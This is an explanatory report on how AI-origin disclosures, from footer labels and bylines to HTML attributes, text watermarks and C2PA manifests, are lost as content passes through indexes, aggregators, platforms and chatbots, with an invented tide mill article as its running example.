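# Why AI-origin disclosures get lost as content passes through indexes and aggregators

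## How a disclosure gets separated from the content it describes

An AI disclosure is a statement that artificial intelligence made or helped make a piece of content. It may be a line of text under an article, a label on a video, or a note inside an image file that only software reads. Authors, publishers and AI companies add disclosures by choice or because a law requires it. But most content circulates well beyond the page or file where its maker put the disclosure. Search engines quote it, scholars cite it, other websites copy it and chatbots summarise it, often without the disclosure.

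### An example

In an invented example, a local history website publishes a 1,200-word article, "How Tide Mills Worked", written by an AI system. The site's editor discloses this in the page footer with the sentence "This article was generated by AI", so anyone who reads to the bottom will see it.

A reader types a question about tide mills into a search engine. The result shows the page's title, the site's name and two lines from the third paragraph, about the gate that traps water at high tide. Those lines answer the question, so the reader never opens the page.

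Another reader finds the article in the reference list of a student's essay. The entry gives the website as author, then the year, title and address. The student has followed the citation style correctly, but it has no field for how a work was written, so the entry omits the AI disclosure.

A third reader finds the entire article on a site that collects pieces about old machinery. The site's scraper, a program that downloads web pages automatically, kept the headline and body but discarded the menu, adverts and footer, so this reader sees all 1,200 words without the label.

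The last reader asks a chatbot. The system behind it finds the paragraph about the gate and passes it to the model without the footer. The model restates the paragraph in two sentences, with a small link at the end.

Some of these readers could still find the footer, because the search result, the reference and the chatbot's link all lead back to the original page, though the scraped copy may have no link. But few people look for a statement they have no reason to expect. OpenAI acknowledged in *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) that "labels only help where people encounter content".

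### Terms

*Disclosure* has no settled meaning in policy. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, analysed 49 American and EU policy documents and found that lawmakers use the word both for the process of indicating AI use and for the identifying information itself. The word can also cover visible and invisible signals, from users or from AI companies. This section uses it to mean the information itself, whether intended for a person or a machine, because that is the more useful sense for tracing a disclosure from place to place.

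*Provenance* is the record of where content came from and what happened to it afterwards. A disclosure may be one entry in that record, but a photograph can have a long provenance (camera, date, two crops) without any use of AI.

A *carrier* is whatever holds the disclosure. The simplest carrier is visible text, such as the footer. File metadata is descriptive data stored in a file alongside the picture, sound or text. C2PA, an open standard, adds a digital signature to the metadata so that tampering can be detected. A watermark is part of the content itself, usually where people cannot perceive it. In text, the watermark is a pattern of word choices. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice between near-equivalents such as "overcast" and "grey", and that anyone with the key can later test for the pattern.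 A registry record is stored outside the content, in a database where people or software can look up the disclosure. The content can be linked to its record by an identifier, a watermark or a fingerprint, which is a short code computed from the content so that altered copies still match.

An *index* is a database that stores selected fields or extracts of works so that people can find them. Search engines and citation databases depend on indexes. An *aggregator* gathers content from many sources and displays it in its own format, as the machinery site does. The *point of encounter* is where a person comes across the content.

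*Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview by the US standards agency NIST, divides the life of AI-made content into creation, publication and consumption. Most of the technical measures it reviews address creation and consumption. Indexes and aggregators operate at the publication stage, where content is published repeatedly.

### Disclosures that never existed

Counts of missing labels can easily mix disclosures that were lost with disclosures that were never made. In March 2026 the online publication Indicator posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos to five social platforms and counted the labels. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 images. Some of the unlabelled items seem never to have had a signed disclosure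 that a platform could lose. The news-industry standards body IPTC summarised the audit in *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, which reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled every item from OpenAI's models. The items they missed must therefore have come from the other two companies in the test, Google and Meta, and Indicator found that Meta did not seem to be adding C2PA metadata, a form of signed disclosure, to what people made on meta.ai.

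Checking a file's metadata before uploading it makes it easier to tell where a disclosure is lost. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters generated a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it contained signed metadata naming OpenAI, and posted it to eight platforms with default settings. None of the eight kept the metadata. Only YouTube displayed a notice, but viewers had to open the description to see it, and its wording ("Altered or synthetic content") did not mention AI. The test used a single clip in October 2025, and Indicator recorded some progress on four of its five platforms by the following March.

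A disclosure can also remain in a database without reaching the reader. Amazon asks authors who use its self-publishing service to declare AI use, but *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) notes that the company does not show these declarations to customers.

Deliberate removal of a disclosure is a separate problem from loss through routine handling. In *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a review of the evidence on AI images and video, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out that the same crop or recompression can be routine handling or an attack, depending on why someone chose it and what that person knew. They write that a test that mixes the two gives a number that "describes neither deployment nor security".

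### Four operations

Ordinary processing comes down to four operations, alone or in combination. The table shows which carriers each one tends to spare.

| Operation | Visible text | File metadata | Watermark | Registry record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copying of a file | Survives if it is inside the file | Survives | Survives | Stays findable |
| Re-encoding a file | Survives if it is part of the picture or text | Often disappears | Often survives, sometimes weaker | Findable through a watermark or a tolerant fingerprint |
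| Extracting chosen fields | Disappears unless it sits in a chosen field | Disappears unless a field exists for it | Survives in whole images and long passages | Findable if the identifier is a chosen field |
| Rewriting | Disappears unless the writer repeats it | Disappears | Survives light editing at best | Findable only through a link or identifier |

An exact copy of a file contains everything in the original, so copying loses a disclosure only when the disclosure is outside the file. For example, when a reader saves an illustration captioned "AI-generated", the saved file doesn't include the caption, because the caption is part of the web page.

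When someone resizes, compresses or converts a picture, sound or video, software re-encodes it, which means decoding it and writing it out as a new file. A screenshot has the same effect. The new file keeps the old metadata only if the software separately copies it. In an earlier test, Indicator found that merely saving an AI-generated video to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere stripped the metadata. A watermark is more likely to survive because it is part of the picture, sound or video itself. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), rates watermarks as resistant to removal by platforms and signed metadata as not resistant. Fingerprints cannot be stripped, but an exact fingerprint fails after the smallest change to a file, while a perceptual one tolerates compression and some cropping.

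Extraction takes some parts of a work and leaves the rest. A citation database takes the title, author and date, and a search engine takes a snippet, the short extract shown in its results. Copying and pasting a paragraph is also extraction, because it keeps the words but leaves behind the page and the file. According to NIST, metadata generally cannot travel with raw text from one document to another. A text watermark can, because it is in the words themselves, but detecting it requires enough of them. A two-line search snippet may be too short. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists very short passages among the cases where detection may fail.

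Rewriting, including summary and translation, replaces the words themselves, so how much of a text watermark remains depends on the text's length and how thoroughly it is rewritten. NIST reports that paraphrasing reduces detection substantially in short texts but only slightly in texts longer than about 400 words. Anthropic acknowledges that a complete rewrite removes the watermark. If an AI model does the rewriting, its answer may have a new watermark. This is evidence that the model wrote the answer, but it would be there even if a human historian had written the article on tide mills.

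### Why loss is usually nobody's decision

In the tide mill example, each system worked as designed, and no one objected to the label or chose to hide it.

The most obvious cause is the fixed database schema, which lists the fields a database can store. If the schema has only a title, an author and a date, the software that fills it in ignores everything else on the page, including any AI disclosure. Adding a field for AI use to one database is easy, but it helps little until publishers supply the value and every later database has a matching field.

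Privacy is another cause, and a good reason to remove some metadata. It can reveal where and when someone took a photograph and with what device. NIST notes that many platforms strip at least some metadata from uploads to protect their users. A routine that deletes the entire metadata block to remove a home's coordinates also deletes the AI disclosure. Someone has to write a rule that deletes the coordinates but keeps the disclosure.

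File size is another reason to strip metadata. A detailed editing history takes up space, which adds up when a site serves many small preview images. NIST lists file size and complexity, along with privacy, among the things designers must weigh against complete metadata.

A disclosure can also be lost because a search result has room for only a few lines, which the search engine fills with the text that best matches the query. "This article was generated by AI" does not match a question about tide mills. For the same reason, a chatbot system that retrieves passages for its model to read tends to skip a disclosure in the footer.

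### The arithmetic of a chain

Small losses add up when content passes through several hands. Suppose that an article goes through four hand-offs, that each keeps the label 80% of the time, and that the four are independent, so that what happens at one has no bearing on the next. The share of copies that still carry the label at the end is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41,

or 41%. The 80% is an invented figure, but it corresponds to something that researchers can measure. Jia and colleagues define the *durability* of a signal as the probability that a checker can still recover it after the processing typical of its route, given that the checker could recover it beforehand. To get 80% of labels through four equal hand-offs, each would need a durability of about 95%.

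Hand-offs are rarely equally reliable, and the least reliable one limits how many labels arrive. If three hand-offs each keep 95% of labels and a fourth keeps 20%, about 17% arrive. Making the first three perfect raises that only to 20%, while improving the fourth to 80% raises it to about 69%. If any hand-off always drops the label, none arrive.

The hand-offs may not be independent. Suppose four in five articles have their label in the headline, the rest have it in the footer, and every hand-off keeps headlines and drops footers. Tested separately on fresh articles, each hand-off would keep 80% of labels. In sequence they would also keep 80%, far more than the 41% calculated by assuming independence, because the first hand-off removes every footer and leaves the later ones nothing more to remove.

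A second carrier gives a publisher less insurance against losing a disclosure when the two carriers tend to fail together. If each survives 80% of the time and they fail independently, at least one survives 96% of the time. If the same operation destroys both, the figure stays at 80%. Jia and colleagues warn that two signals that look independent may fail together.

### Why a missing label does not show human origin

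Losses on this scale make a missing label weak evidence of human authorship. In a hypothetical pool of 2,000 article copies, half are by people and half by AI. Every AI article began with a disclosure, and 41% of the AI copies still have it. That leaves 590 unlabelled AI copies alongside the 1,000 human ones, so an unlabelled copy picked at random has a 37% chance of being by AI, compared with 50% for any copy in the pool. If only half of the AI articles had a disclosure in the first place, the chance is 44%, only slightly below 50%.

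The companies that apply the marks give the same advice about their own tools. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the guide to its checking service, tells developers that a "not_detected" result does not prove that a person made the content or that OpenAI's models did not. The metadata may be gone, the watermark may have degraded, or the file may date from before OpenAI added them. The service also does not detect content from other companies' models. Anthropic lists similar limitations for Claude.

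The Royal Society's *Generative AI, content provenance and a public service internet* summarises a 2022 workshop where participants worried that once people treat provenance labels as a sign of truth, they will distrust truthful material that has none, such as footage from an old device.

A missing label can be evidence that a person wrote something, if AI content in that place is normally labeled. NIST allows for this, at least in some contexts, if provenance data becomes widespread. If the history website labels every AI article it publishes, a page on that site without the footer is probably a person's work. Readers can't conclude this from a search result for the same page, because the result would look the same whether or not the page had the footer.

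## Stating AI origin in the text, the byline and the web page

The wording and position of an AI-use disclosure affect how likely other systems are to copy it. A detailed disclosure helps someone who has the whole work, but a short one fits more easily into the parts those systems copy, such as the title.

### How much detail to give

The shortest disclosure is a yes-or-no label, such as "AI was used in the preparation of this manuscript". Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, calls that sentence "often true but weak". It is equally true whether a chatbot checked the punctuation or wrote the argument, and it doesn't show whether anyone reviewed the output.

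Xexéo proposes describing AI use along several facets because a single scale from "human" to "AI" mixes up different questions. For example, a person might fully review a machine-written paragraph, or write every sentence of a paragraph based on a chatbot's idea. Xexéo's core model has three facets: Form, Generation and Evaluation. An extended model adds Intent, Control and Traceability. Traceability includes whether the author kept the prompts and intermediate drafts. Authors can apply the facets to a whole document or a single paragraph. He applies the model to his own article but does not test whether others would apply it in the same way.

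Some existing rules already require part of this. Xexéo cites guidance from the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society that requires authors to name the AI system, identify the sections with AI-generated content and describe the level of use. He also discusses the ethicists Resnik and Hosseini, who argue that the duty to disclose should depend on whether the AI use was intentional, significant and relevant to judging the work. By that standard, a paragraph-by-paragraph record of spelling corrections would be unnecessary.

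A form can make detailed statements of AI use easier to write. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) presents one that asks authors about their use of AI tools and then generates a statement for the manuscript. The researchers based the design on the policies of 11 publishers, 100 recent publications, earlier studies of disclosure and sessions with 11 academics. They then asked 31 academic authors to write one statement unaided and produce another with the form. The statements from the form were 127 characters longer on average, met more of the researchers' criteria for completeness and gave a clearer breakdown of AI use across research and writing. Participants preferred them to their unaided statements, provided they could edit the result. The researchers found no drop in comfort, although they had expected that spelling out AI use might make authors uncomfortable.

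The study is small. Even a complete statement can be inaccurate, because the form relies on the author's memory. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were asked, a week after a writing task, whether ideas had been their own or the AI's, and often misremembered. Errors were most common among those who had mixed their own work with the AI's. Authors who note their AI use as they write will have less to recall later.

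A rule that only requires disclosure may produce little useful information. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) describes serving on the programme committee of SODA 2027, an algorithms conference that required authors to disclose AI use. He found the policy too vague to be useful, and said that even among well-intentioned authors, only a few gave enough detail. His essay opens with a more specific disclosure. It names the model (GPT-5.6 Sol), lists four tasks he used it for, including a search for legal precedents and help with the bibliography, and states that all of the writing is human.

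De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, similarly advises mathematicians to name the model, the theorem or section it contributed to, and whether it was used for exploring, proving or reviewing. He warns that in mathematics "proofreading" can mean checking the language or checking the proof. CTAN's *mathAIdisclose*, an add-on released in October 2026 for the typesetting system LaTeX, helps by linking each disclosure to a numbered theorem, lemma or definition and printing the disclosures as footnotes or at the end of the paper.

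None of these statements would fit in a title or a search result. An author can put a disclosure of a few words near the top, where other systems are likely to copy it, and a full account further down. The short disclosure should at least distinguish "AI-generated" from "AI-assisted", since many readers will see nothing else.

### Where to put it

The table shows which parts of a work usually reach readers elsewhere, though services differ. The last column applies when a chatbot's retrieval system has picked one passage from the middle of the work.

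| Position of the disclosure | Reference list | Search result | Scraped copy | Passage given to a chatbot's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Yes | Usually | Yes | Often, as the name of the source |
| Byline | Yes | Usually in scholarly search, sometimes elsewhere | Often | Sometimes |
| Abstract | No, though many citation databases store it | Sometimes | Usually | No |
| First sentence | No | Sometimes | Yes | No |
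| Footnote | No | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Acknowledgements | No | Rarely | Usually, if the copy is complete | No |
| Site-wide notice | No | Rarely | No | No |

As content passes through indexes and aggregators, the title stays with it longer than any other part. If the history website from the earlier example had called its article "How Tide Mills Worked (AI-generated)", the disclosure would probably have reached the person searching, the reader of the student's essay and the visitor to the machinery site. But a title has room for only a word or two of disclosure, and a label there would give AI's role too much prominence if AI had only translated the article.

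A disclosure in the first sentence works best when the sentence also states the subject, as in "This AI-generated article explains how tide mills trapped water at high tide". Unlike a disclosure in the footer, that sentence matches a search about tide mills, and anyone who copies it would have to rewrite it to remove the disclosure. A passage copied from the third paragraph would still carry no disclosure.

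A site-wide notice, such as a line on the "About" page, takes the least work because the publisher writes it once to cover all articles. It is also the easiest to lose, since it is usually not on the same page as the article.

AI statements in academic papers mostly appear in sections that citations leave out. From 14 to 18 September 2026, De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, opened every new paper in classical analysis and representation theory on arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals publish them. Of the 152 papers, 85 had no AI statement, 53 reported using AI for the mathematics itself, 8 reported using it only for things like language, typesetting or figures, and 6 stated that the authors had used no AI. The statements were typically at the end of the introduction, in the acknowledgements or in a separate AI section.

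Altogether, 61 papers (40%) disclosed some use of AI, but someone who saw only the title, authors and abstract would normally not have known this. De Bie did not count how many statements appeared in each position, so there may have been exceptions.

One week in two fields is a narrow sample, but broader figures also show disclosure rising rapidly. Abrishami's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. In August, 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026).

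Some of the 85 papers without a statement may still have involved AI, and De Bie suspects that his count understates real use. He asks authors who used no AI to state that too. He emailed each paper's authors and had received 33 replies when he wrote up the results. Several authors promised to add a statement in their first revision. Readers of the revised version will see the statement, but copies that other sites made of the first version will still lack it.

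Authors often put disclosures in the acknowledgements because publishers tell them to. Ahmetoglu and colleagues note that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large computer science publisher, recommends this. A few journals collect the information in a cover letter or submission form, which readers do not normally see. De Bie reports that the publisher Springer plans to make AI statements obligatory for new submissions by the end of 2026. More rules of this kind will produce more statements, but they will not make those statements more likely to stay with the content when it is indexed or republished.

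LLMpedia, an encyclopedia written by language models, puts its disclosure at the top of the page. In its article *Crossref Metadata Schema*, the words "Generated by GPT-5-mini" appear under the title. A note below them says that a model wrote the article automatically from what it had learned in training, without looking anything up, and that the article may contain errors. But the notice is separate from the article's text, which begins with an ordinary definition, so a person who quotes the first paragraph omits the disclosure. A citation would still include the site's name, which is a useful clue for readers who know that LLM stands for "large language model".

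### Naming an AI in the byline

Reference lists almost always include authors' names, so some publishers have put the disclosure in the byline. The Unfinishable Map is a website of philosophical articles that Andy Southgate writes with Anthropic's Claude models. Each article's metadata records the model, the date and the AI's contribution on a scale from 0 to 100. The site's *Notes About Claude Authorship* (2026) points out that this metadata "doesn't travel with the citation", so a reader who finds a paper through an academic index may see only Southgate's name.

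Southgate lists the AI as a co-author under a name that encodes the model. "Claude Oquatre-cinq" stands for Claude Opus 4.5 (*quatre* and *cinq* are French for four and five), and "Claude Sonquatre-cinq" for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The site invented these names, which Anthropic has not endorsed, and describes them as imperfect but better than leaving the AI out.

These names will reach many more places than the metadata will, but readers may not recognise them as a disclosure. Claude is also a common French first name, and the surname looks French. Many citation styles reduce first names to initials, which turns the co-author into "Oquatre-cinq, C." and removes the only part that most people would connect with AI. "Claude Opus 4.5", entered as a single unit as databases store an organisation's name, would be clearer, but a journal or preprint server that bans AI authors could also spot and reject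 it more easily.

Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic lists Claude as the author of its mathematical results, while OpenAI signs its papers as a company. In *Authorship in the AI Age*, the computer scientist Fortnow (2026) discusses an early case, the May 2026 paper on Paul Erdős's unit distance problem in geometry, which has "OpenAI" as its only author. He compares it to the paper confirming the Higgs boson, whose author line reads "ATLAS Collaboration", though that paper names its nearly three thousand authors at the end. Because OpenAI also publishes work by its human staff, readers cannot tell from a reference to "OpenAI (2026)" whether people or a model found the proof.

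*What does generative AI mean for science?*, by Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, describes a February 2026 preprint by four theoretical physicists and Kevin Weil of OpenAI, who was an author "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2. A reference list that gives only names will show five people and omit the byline's disclosure about ChatGPT.

Many publishers reject AI authors because they expect an author to answer for the work. Fortnow quotes the position of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which most publishers follow, that AI tools "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work" and, because they have no legal status, cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. Pennock (2026) argues in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that nobody can hold an AI agent morally responsible for its contribution, so the scientists who use it must oversee it,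 disclose accurately what it did and answer questions about the research. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, also reserves authorship for humans.

OpenAI replies that a human byline can itself be misleading. The blog post *Quick clarification on authorship* quotes the company's August 2026 statement that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI "would misrepresent" the system's contribution. OpenAI added that its staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and that it took responsibility for their correctness. This separates credit from responsibility, and one commenter on the post objects that both should go to the same party. Another answers that ACM already makes every author responsible for the entire paper, so a human who signs alongside an AI would be accountable for the AI's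 part as well. ACM's current rules don't allow an AI co-author, however. They require each author to be an identifiable human and exclude collective authorship, which rules out "OpenAI" as well as "Claude".

The commenter's answer meets the accountability objection when a person signs too, but not when a model is the sole author and nobody has agreed to take responsibility for it. However, COPE's rule keeps the AI's name out of one of the few fields that citations copy, and publishers direct the disclosure to sections that citations omit. Authors can follow the rule and still inform people who see only the citation by listing humans in the byline and putting the disclosure in the title, for example "An AI-generated proof of…".

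### Labelling the page's code

A publisher can also record AI involvement in a page's HTML, the code that web pages are written in, where software can read it without interpreting a sentence. HTML has no standard way to do this. Weekly (2026) proposed one in January in *Proposal*, posted to a mailing list of the web standards body W3C, and his explainer, *AI Content Disclosure for HTML*, gives the details. The proposed label, `ai-disclosure`, has four main values.

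| Value | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `none` | No AI involvement | A reporter's own investigation |
| `ai-assisted` | A person wrote the text and AI edited or refined it | AI grammar correction or translation |
| `ai-generated` | AI wrote the text with human prompting or review | A draft written from a prompt |
| `autonomous` | AI wrote the text without human oversight | An automated weather report |

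Publishers can use the label at two levels. A meta tag, a line of code that browsers do not display, covers the whole page and can have a fifth value, `mixed`. An attribute, a setting on one element of the page, covers a single article, box or paragraph. A newspaper could therefore mark an investigation `none` and the AI summary beside it `ai-generated`. Naming the model and its provider is optional.

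An element without its own label inherits the value of the nearest labelled element that contains it, or the page's value if no such element exists. If the page has no label either, the value is "unknown". Weekly chose this default so that software would not treat every unlabelled page as human work.

Inheritance saves effort on the original page, but the label can be lost or replaced when someone copies part of it. Suppose the history website marks its tide mill article `ai-generated`. The paragraph about the gate inherits that value and has no attribute of its own. If another site copies only that paragraph's code into an unlabelled page, its status becomes unknown. If the new page has a meta tag with the value `none`, the paragraph inherits that value and is wrongly marked as involving no AI. A publisher who expects others to reuse single paragraphs can reduce this risk by repeating the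 attribute on each one, but this helps only if the other site copies the attribute along with the words.

The proposal is still a draft. W3C's *AI Content Disclosure Community Group*, which Weekly proposed in February 2026, held its first public meeting in May. According to W3C (2026), the group scheduled a vote to ratify its final draft report for 5 October. W3C hosts such groups without endorsing their work, so ratification would not make the attribute a web standard. A related proposal, IETF's *AI Content Disclosure Header*, would have put the disclosure in the information a server sends with a page, but that draft has expired. It could describe only a whole response, so it could not have separated the investigation from the AI summary.

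Even if publishers adopt the attribute, no browser or search engine has to display it. Weekly's explainer leaves display to browser makers and suggests they might add an indicator to the address bar or have screen readers announce AI-generated passages. It also acknowledges that some laws require a visible notice, which hidden code can't provide.

On the mailing list, the researcher Fabien Gandon asked what incentives publishers would have to use the attribute, apart from EU regulation. Weekly's explainer compares it to `nofollow`, a voluntary label on links that many websites adopted. But website owners had a reason to use `nofollow` because the major search engines had agreed to act on it, and they have made no such commitment for `ai-disclosure`.

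### When the label disappears but the code remains

Some websites already publish tags of this kind. Drupal's *AI Disclosure* describes a module for Drupal, a free system for building websites. Editors choose one of nine grades of AI involvement, from `human_only` to `ai_deepfake`. The module then adds machine-readable information to the page and, if the chosen grade requires it, a label that readers can see.

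The module and Weekly's proposal use different vocabularies. *Drupal and C2PA* (Pagano, 2026), an article by the module's creator, has an `ai-disclosure` meta tag in its code with a value that begins with `ai_translated`. That is not one of Weekly's values; under his definitions, AI translation counts as `ai-assisted`. A program built to read only Weekly's values would find the tag but could not interpret it unless someone had written a rule to convert one vocabulary to the other.

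A disclosure can also disappear on the publisher's own site, before anyone copies the page. *EU AI Act Article 50 and AI Labels in Drupal* (Joseph, 2026) reports a test of the module by the Drupal news site The DropTimes. The test used Drupal Canvas, a page-building tool whose templates determine which stored fields appear on the page. When the template omitted the module's standard disclosure field, the page showed no visible label, even though the editor had recorded the AI use correctly and software could still detect it from the metadata in the code.

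The DropTimes fixed the problem by adding the module's separate compact label to the template. This was a single local test of a beta module, so it does not show how often labels disappear this way. The test revealed a mistake that an automated check of the page's metadata would miss, but an editor could catch by opening the published article and looking for the label.

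## Attaching signed metadata to a file with C2PA

A C2PA disclosure is inside the image file, so it stays with a copy that a reader saves, unlike a label in a web page's code. Its digital signature also lets software identify the signer. An industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), publishes the standard. Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have seats on its steering committee, and C2PA (2026) announced in July that TikTok had joined them.

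C2PA calls the signed record a *manifest*. The manifest's public name is Content Credentials, and websites that display it usually put a small "cr" icon on the image.

### What a manifest contains

C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, describes a manifest as a set of assertions, a claim and a signature. Suppose that the editor of the history website uses an AI image generator to make a drawing of a tide mill for the article. A generator that supports C2PA builds the manifest as follows:

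1. It writes the assertions, which are statements about the file. One of them records that the generator created the image, names the software and gives the *digital source type*, a term from a vocabulary that IPTC maintains. The term for an image made entirely by a generative model is `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`. This is the AI disclosure.
2. It computes a hash of the file, a short code that changes if even one byte changes, and stores the hash as another assertion.
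3. It lists the assertions in a claim, with a hash of each one.
4. It signs the claim with a secret key, adds a certificate that identifies the signer, and embeds the manifest in the file.

The file's hash ties the manifest to this particular image. Because the manifest is in the same file, the hash has to leave out the manifest's bytes. In one example from the specification, the hash leaves out 4,213 bytes starting at position 9,960 (C2PA, 2026). The software reserves a gap of that size, hashes everything around it and then writes the manifest into the gap. The software may also leave out ordinary metadata, such as a photo's orientation, if nothing an attacker put there could materially affect how people interpret the file.

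The company behind the software, not the publisher, normally signs the manifest. According to IPTC (2026), C2PA tightened its rules so that only hardware and software products sign manifests. A publisher that wants its own name in the record adds an identity assertion with a second certificate, which costs from hundreds to low thousands of dollars a year. Without that assertion, the manifest in the tide mill drawing would name the AI company but not the history website.

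The digital source type can also go in a file's unsigned photo metadata. This is simpler, but software can't check who wrote the value or whether someone changed it.

### What a valid result means

A validator is a program that checks a manifest's signature and certificate, compares its assertions with the claim, and hashes the file again to see whether the result matches the one recorded in the manifest. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) calls a manifest "valid" if it is intact, and "trusted" if it also comes from a signer on C2PA's trust list.

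Neither result shows that the content is accurate. If the AI drawing has the mill's gate opening the wrong way, its manifest will still pass every check. The AI disclosure is only the signer's statement. Validators do not examine the picture for signs of AI, so an image with the wrong source type would pass too. In a white paper, C2PA (2025) explains that its credentials show whether provenance information is well-formed and free from tampering, not whether it is true.

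The record can also have gaps. An artist might generate a picture with an AI program, retouch it in another program that does not support C2PA, and export it from a third that does. The third program can sign a valid manifest that starts with the export. So a valid manifest that doesn't mention AI is weak evidence that nobody used AI, unless the record begins when a source the reader trusts, such as a camera, created the file.

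### Resizing a signed image

The history website's drawing is 2,400 pixels wide. The editor posts it on a social media platform, whose server re-encodes it as an 800-pixel-wide copy for the feed. The software determines what happens to the manifest.

In the simplest case, the server writes out only the new pixels, and the manifest is lost. A validator then reports that it found no Content Credentials, as it would for a picture that never had any.

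If the server copies the old manifest into the new file, the manifest fails validation. Its signature is still genuine because nobody has altered the claim, but the manifest contains the hash of the 2,400-pixel file. The validator computes a different hash for the 800-pixel file and reports that the content has changed since signing. A doctored photograph would produce the same result, and IPTC points out that the tools cannot distinguish malicious changes from innocent ones. A person could still read the AI disclosure in the failed manifest, but C2PA advises people to treat content with invalid credentials cautiously.

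To keep a valid manifest, the platform has to sign a new one:

1. Before resizing, it validates the original manifest.
2. It makes the 800-pixel copy and computes its hash.
3. It writes a new manifest with that hash, records the resizing as an action and lists the original image as an *ingredient*, C2PA's term for a file that went into making another. The relationship `parentOf` marks the original as the file from which the new one derives.
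4. It signs the new manifest with its own certificate and embeds it together with the original manifest.

C2PA requires this pattern when, for example, someone repackages a video from many small streaming files into one. A validator can compare only the newest manifest with the file it is checking, since the 2,400-pixel original is no longer there. Viewers must trust the platform's statement that the small picture came from the signed large one, as well as the AI company's statement about how it made the large one. The AI disclosure is in the older manifest, so software that displays a label has to search the ingredients for it.

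Re-signing takes work because a website's content management system may produce half a dozen versions of each image for different screens, and IPTC advises publishers to make sure all of them are signed. Many content delivery networks, the services that store copies of a site's files near its readers, can be set to keep metadata, which is enough if the network passes on the file unchanged. If the network also compresses or resizes images, the old manifest no longer matches the file, so keeping it leaves the image with an invalid credential instead of none.

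C2PA also makes files larger. The software engineer Goedecke estimates that it adds tens or hundreds of kilobytes to each file. A 100-kilobyte manifest would make a 20-kilobyte thumbnail six times as large. To keep the file smaller, the specification allows the manifest to be stored elsewhere, with only a reference to it in the file. However, software that writes out only pixels drops the reference as easily as it drops an embedded manifest.

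Careful publishers can drop an AI disclosure too. IPTC notes that few tools can yet properly redact private details, such as a photographer's location, from a manifest, so for now it recommends "clean slate stamping". The publisher strips all C2PA metadata just before publication and signs a new manifest with only the information it will vouch for. This protects sources but also removes the AI company's statement about how it made the image, so someone at the publisher has to add the digital source type to the new manifest to keep the disclosure.

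### Whether C2PA covers plain text

Published accounts differ on whether C2PA works for plain text, partly because the answer changed recently. C2PA's implementation guidance for version 2.3 still lists text among the formats that cannot contain a manifest. But the specification for the same version, dated January 2026, added a way to embed one in text, and C2PA announced the change in February. NIST's 2024 observation that metadata generally cannot travel with raw text predates this change.

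Version 2.4, which C2PA's guidance listed as current in July 2026, does cover text. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, a software library from a company that helped write this part of the standard, lists three methods:

- For web pages, the manifest or a link to it goes in the page's head, a part of the code that browsers do not show as text.
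- For structured files such as program code, it goes in a comment or in a block of settings at the top.
- For text with no structure, it goes at the end of the text as a run of invisible characters.

The last method uses variation selectors, characters that normally set which version of the preceding character appears, such as the black-and-white or colour form of an emoji. There are 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte, so software can write any manifest as a string of selectors. A 4,000-byte manifest becomes about 4,000 invisible characters, which take up as much as 16 kilobytes, compared with about 7 kilobytes for the visible words of a 1,200-word article.

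Copying and pasting can preserve such a manifest only if the reader copies all the text and changes nothing. The table follows from the specification's rules for placing and checking the manifest.

| What the reader copies | Manifest in invisible characters | Manifest in the web page's head |
|---|---|---|
| The whole text, unchanged | Stays valid if the receiving program keeps the characters | Lost |
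| One paragraph from the middle | Lost | Lost |
| The last paragraph, with the invisible characters | Present but fails validation | Lost |
| The whole text, with one word then changed | Present but fails validation | Lost |

A student who copies the paragraph about the gate from the tide mill article would therefore lose the disclosure under either method. According to the programming library *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the specification says publishers should use invisible characters only where no other method is feasible. For a web article, they should put the manifest in the page's head, which is never copied along with the text.

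The method that can survive copying also has critics among the people who maintain Unicode, the standard for representing text on computers. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, Constable and Hadley (2026) told Unicode's technical committee in January 2026 that C2PA uses valid characters in a way that breaks Unicode's rules for them. They accept that a manifest at the end of a text is unlikely to interfere with search or display. Still, a program that removes stray invisible characters from pasted text would be deleting characters that should not be there under Unicode's rules.

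C2PA is better suited to a text file that people pass on whole, such as a PDF report, than to passages they quote. For quotations, a disclosure written into the quoted text is more reliable.

### Showing a label and keeping the data

A platform can use a manifest to disclose AI use to its own users and then discard the manifest. LinkedIn puts the "cr" icon on images with valid credentials, and anyone who clicks it can see which tool made the image and who signed the manifest. But IPTC found that the image file LinkedIn displays no longer contains the C2PA metadata, so users cannot check LinkedIn's summary with an independent validator. If a user saves the image and posts it elsewhere, the next platform has no manifest to read, unless it can find the original through a watermark or registry.

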